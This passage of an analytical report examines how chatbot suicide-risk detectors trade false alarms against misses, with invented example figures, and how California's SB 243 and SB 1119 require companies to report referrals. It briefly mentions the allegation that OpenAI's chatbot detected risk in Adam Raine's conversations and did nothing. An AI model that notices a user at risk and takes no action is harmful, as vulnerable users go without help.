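The claim is more plausible if it means that a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm. That is a good argument for banners and other low-burden actions, and the cost simulation that justified telephone calls to patients at a precision below 1% supports the same conclusion in medicine. Taken literally, the claim would set the threshold at zero, which nobody proposes. A company would then have to alert the family of every user, including those who had only asked for a recipe, because the probability of risk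 is never exactly zero.

The claim is weaker for drastic actions, because most missed disclosures don't lead to a death and most alerts wouldn't prevent one. Suppose one in 1,000 users who disclose suicidal thoughts would die soon afterwards without an alert, and an alert would prevent one in ten of those deaths. The company would need 10,000 correct alerts to prevent one death. With 100 false alarms for each correct alert, it would also raise a million false alarms.

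If a safeguard saved one life for every million false alarms, that might be acceptable when each false alarm only showed someone an unnecessary banner. It would not be acceptable if each one sent police and even one visit in 100,000 led to a death, because the unnecessary visits would cause ten deaths. These rates are invented. People who describe a plan and an immediate intention to act are at much higher risk than other users, which is a reason to reserve police contact for them and to use it only after someone has read the conversation.

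People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines, and others hide their suicidal thoughts altogether, because they fear involuntary hospitalisation.

If people stop disclosing, a safeguard can seem to improve while it reaches fewer of them. The numbers in this example are invented:

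| | Banner only | Banner and alerts to relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Users with suicidal thoughts who would disclose them | 1,000 | 750 |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Users found | 800 | 675 |

Recall rises by ten percentage points, but the company finds 125 fewer people. The 250 who no longer disclose don't count as misses, because they write nothing that a detector, or even a clinician reading every conversation, could find. Measuring this effect would require asking users directly, or comparing how often people disclose with and without the alerts.

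Alerts might still do more good overall. A relative could help much more than a banner, and some people may disclose more readily if they know that someone will respond. The companies that run these systems have the best data for testing this, but OpenAI's announcements include no such comparison.

### What California requires companies to count

California was early to regulate how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Its law SB 243, enacted on 13 October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

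*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

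The number of referrals includes both correct referrals and false alarms, so very different systems can produce the same number. In the table, three imaginary companies each refer users in 10,000 conversations.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-bearing conversations | 5,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct referrals | 4,500 | 9,500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 5,500 | 500 | 9,800 |
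| Precision | 45% | 95% | 2% |
| Recall | 90% | 19% | 10% |

Company A finds nearly everyone who needs a referral, Company B misses four in five of them, and Company C sends almost all its referrals to people who don't need them. A regulator who saw only the yearly count couldn't tell the three companies apart. The regulator also couldn't interpret a rise from 10,000 to 15,000, which might come from more users, more distress, better detection, more false alarms or a decision to repeat the banner more often.

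The July 2025 version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary. The legislature later dropped the audits and replaced the two counts with the number of referrals.

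The earlier counts would not have measured precision or recall either. But comparing detections with referrals could have shown that a company often detected risk and did nothing, which is what Adam Raine's parents allege about OpenAI. The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have covered a danger that the number of referrals leaves out.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without defining them or setting a minimum accuracy. A strict reading might require a company to know its detector's error rates. But the annual report can contain only the items the law lists, so the company would have to publish those rates elsewhere.

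The law's penalties may encourage false alarms. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Failing to refer a suicidal user could be a violation, but making an unnecessary referral is not, so a cautious company would lower its threshold for referrals. This is probably harmless as long as a referral is only a banner.

AB 1988 would have provided better evidence of precision. Operators would have had to report every crisis expression they detected, every pause and every action that followed. If the reports had included how often a moderator found no real crisis, the state could have estimated what share of pauses were false alarms. Recall would have remained unknown, because moderators would have reviewed only what the software had detected.

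A newer California law, SB 1119, covers alerts about children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines a child is at credible and imminent risk must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described a stricter rule, reporting that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

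The operator must tell the child about any such notification, and the duty to notify doesn't apply if telling the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. The exception covers cases where even a correct alert could do damage. To apply it, an operator would have to judge from a conversation both whether the child is in danger and whether the parent is part of that danger, and a detector's precision measures only how often its alerts are right about the first.

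Adam's Law also brings back independent audits, at first only for companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Existing chatbots need one by 1 January 2029, and then every two years. The auditor must document how the operator tested whether its protections work. This could include recall and false alarms, but the law doesn't require either figure. The public will see only a high-level summary. Adam's Law leaves SB 243's yearly count of referrals unchanged.

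Even an exact count would be hard to compare between companies, because they don't agree on what they are counting. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the industry has no common position on basic matters, including how to identify suicidal thoughts, when to involve a human and how to report results without exposing users. At the March 2026 workshop for which they prepared their primer, AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicidal crises broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to test themselves by their own rules. Participants also wanted a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations for researchers.

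Without shared definitions, one company could count a banner shown for any short story about suicide as a referral, while another could count only banners shown after statements of suicidal intent. The company with more referrals might have more users in distress, or just more users writing fiction about suicide.
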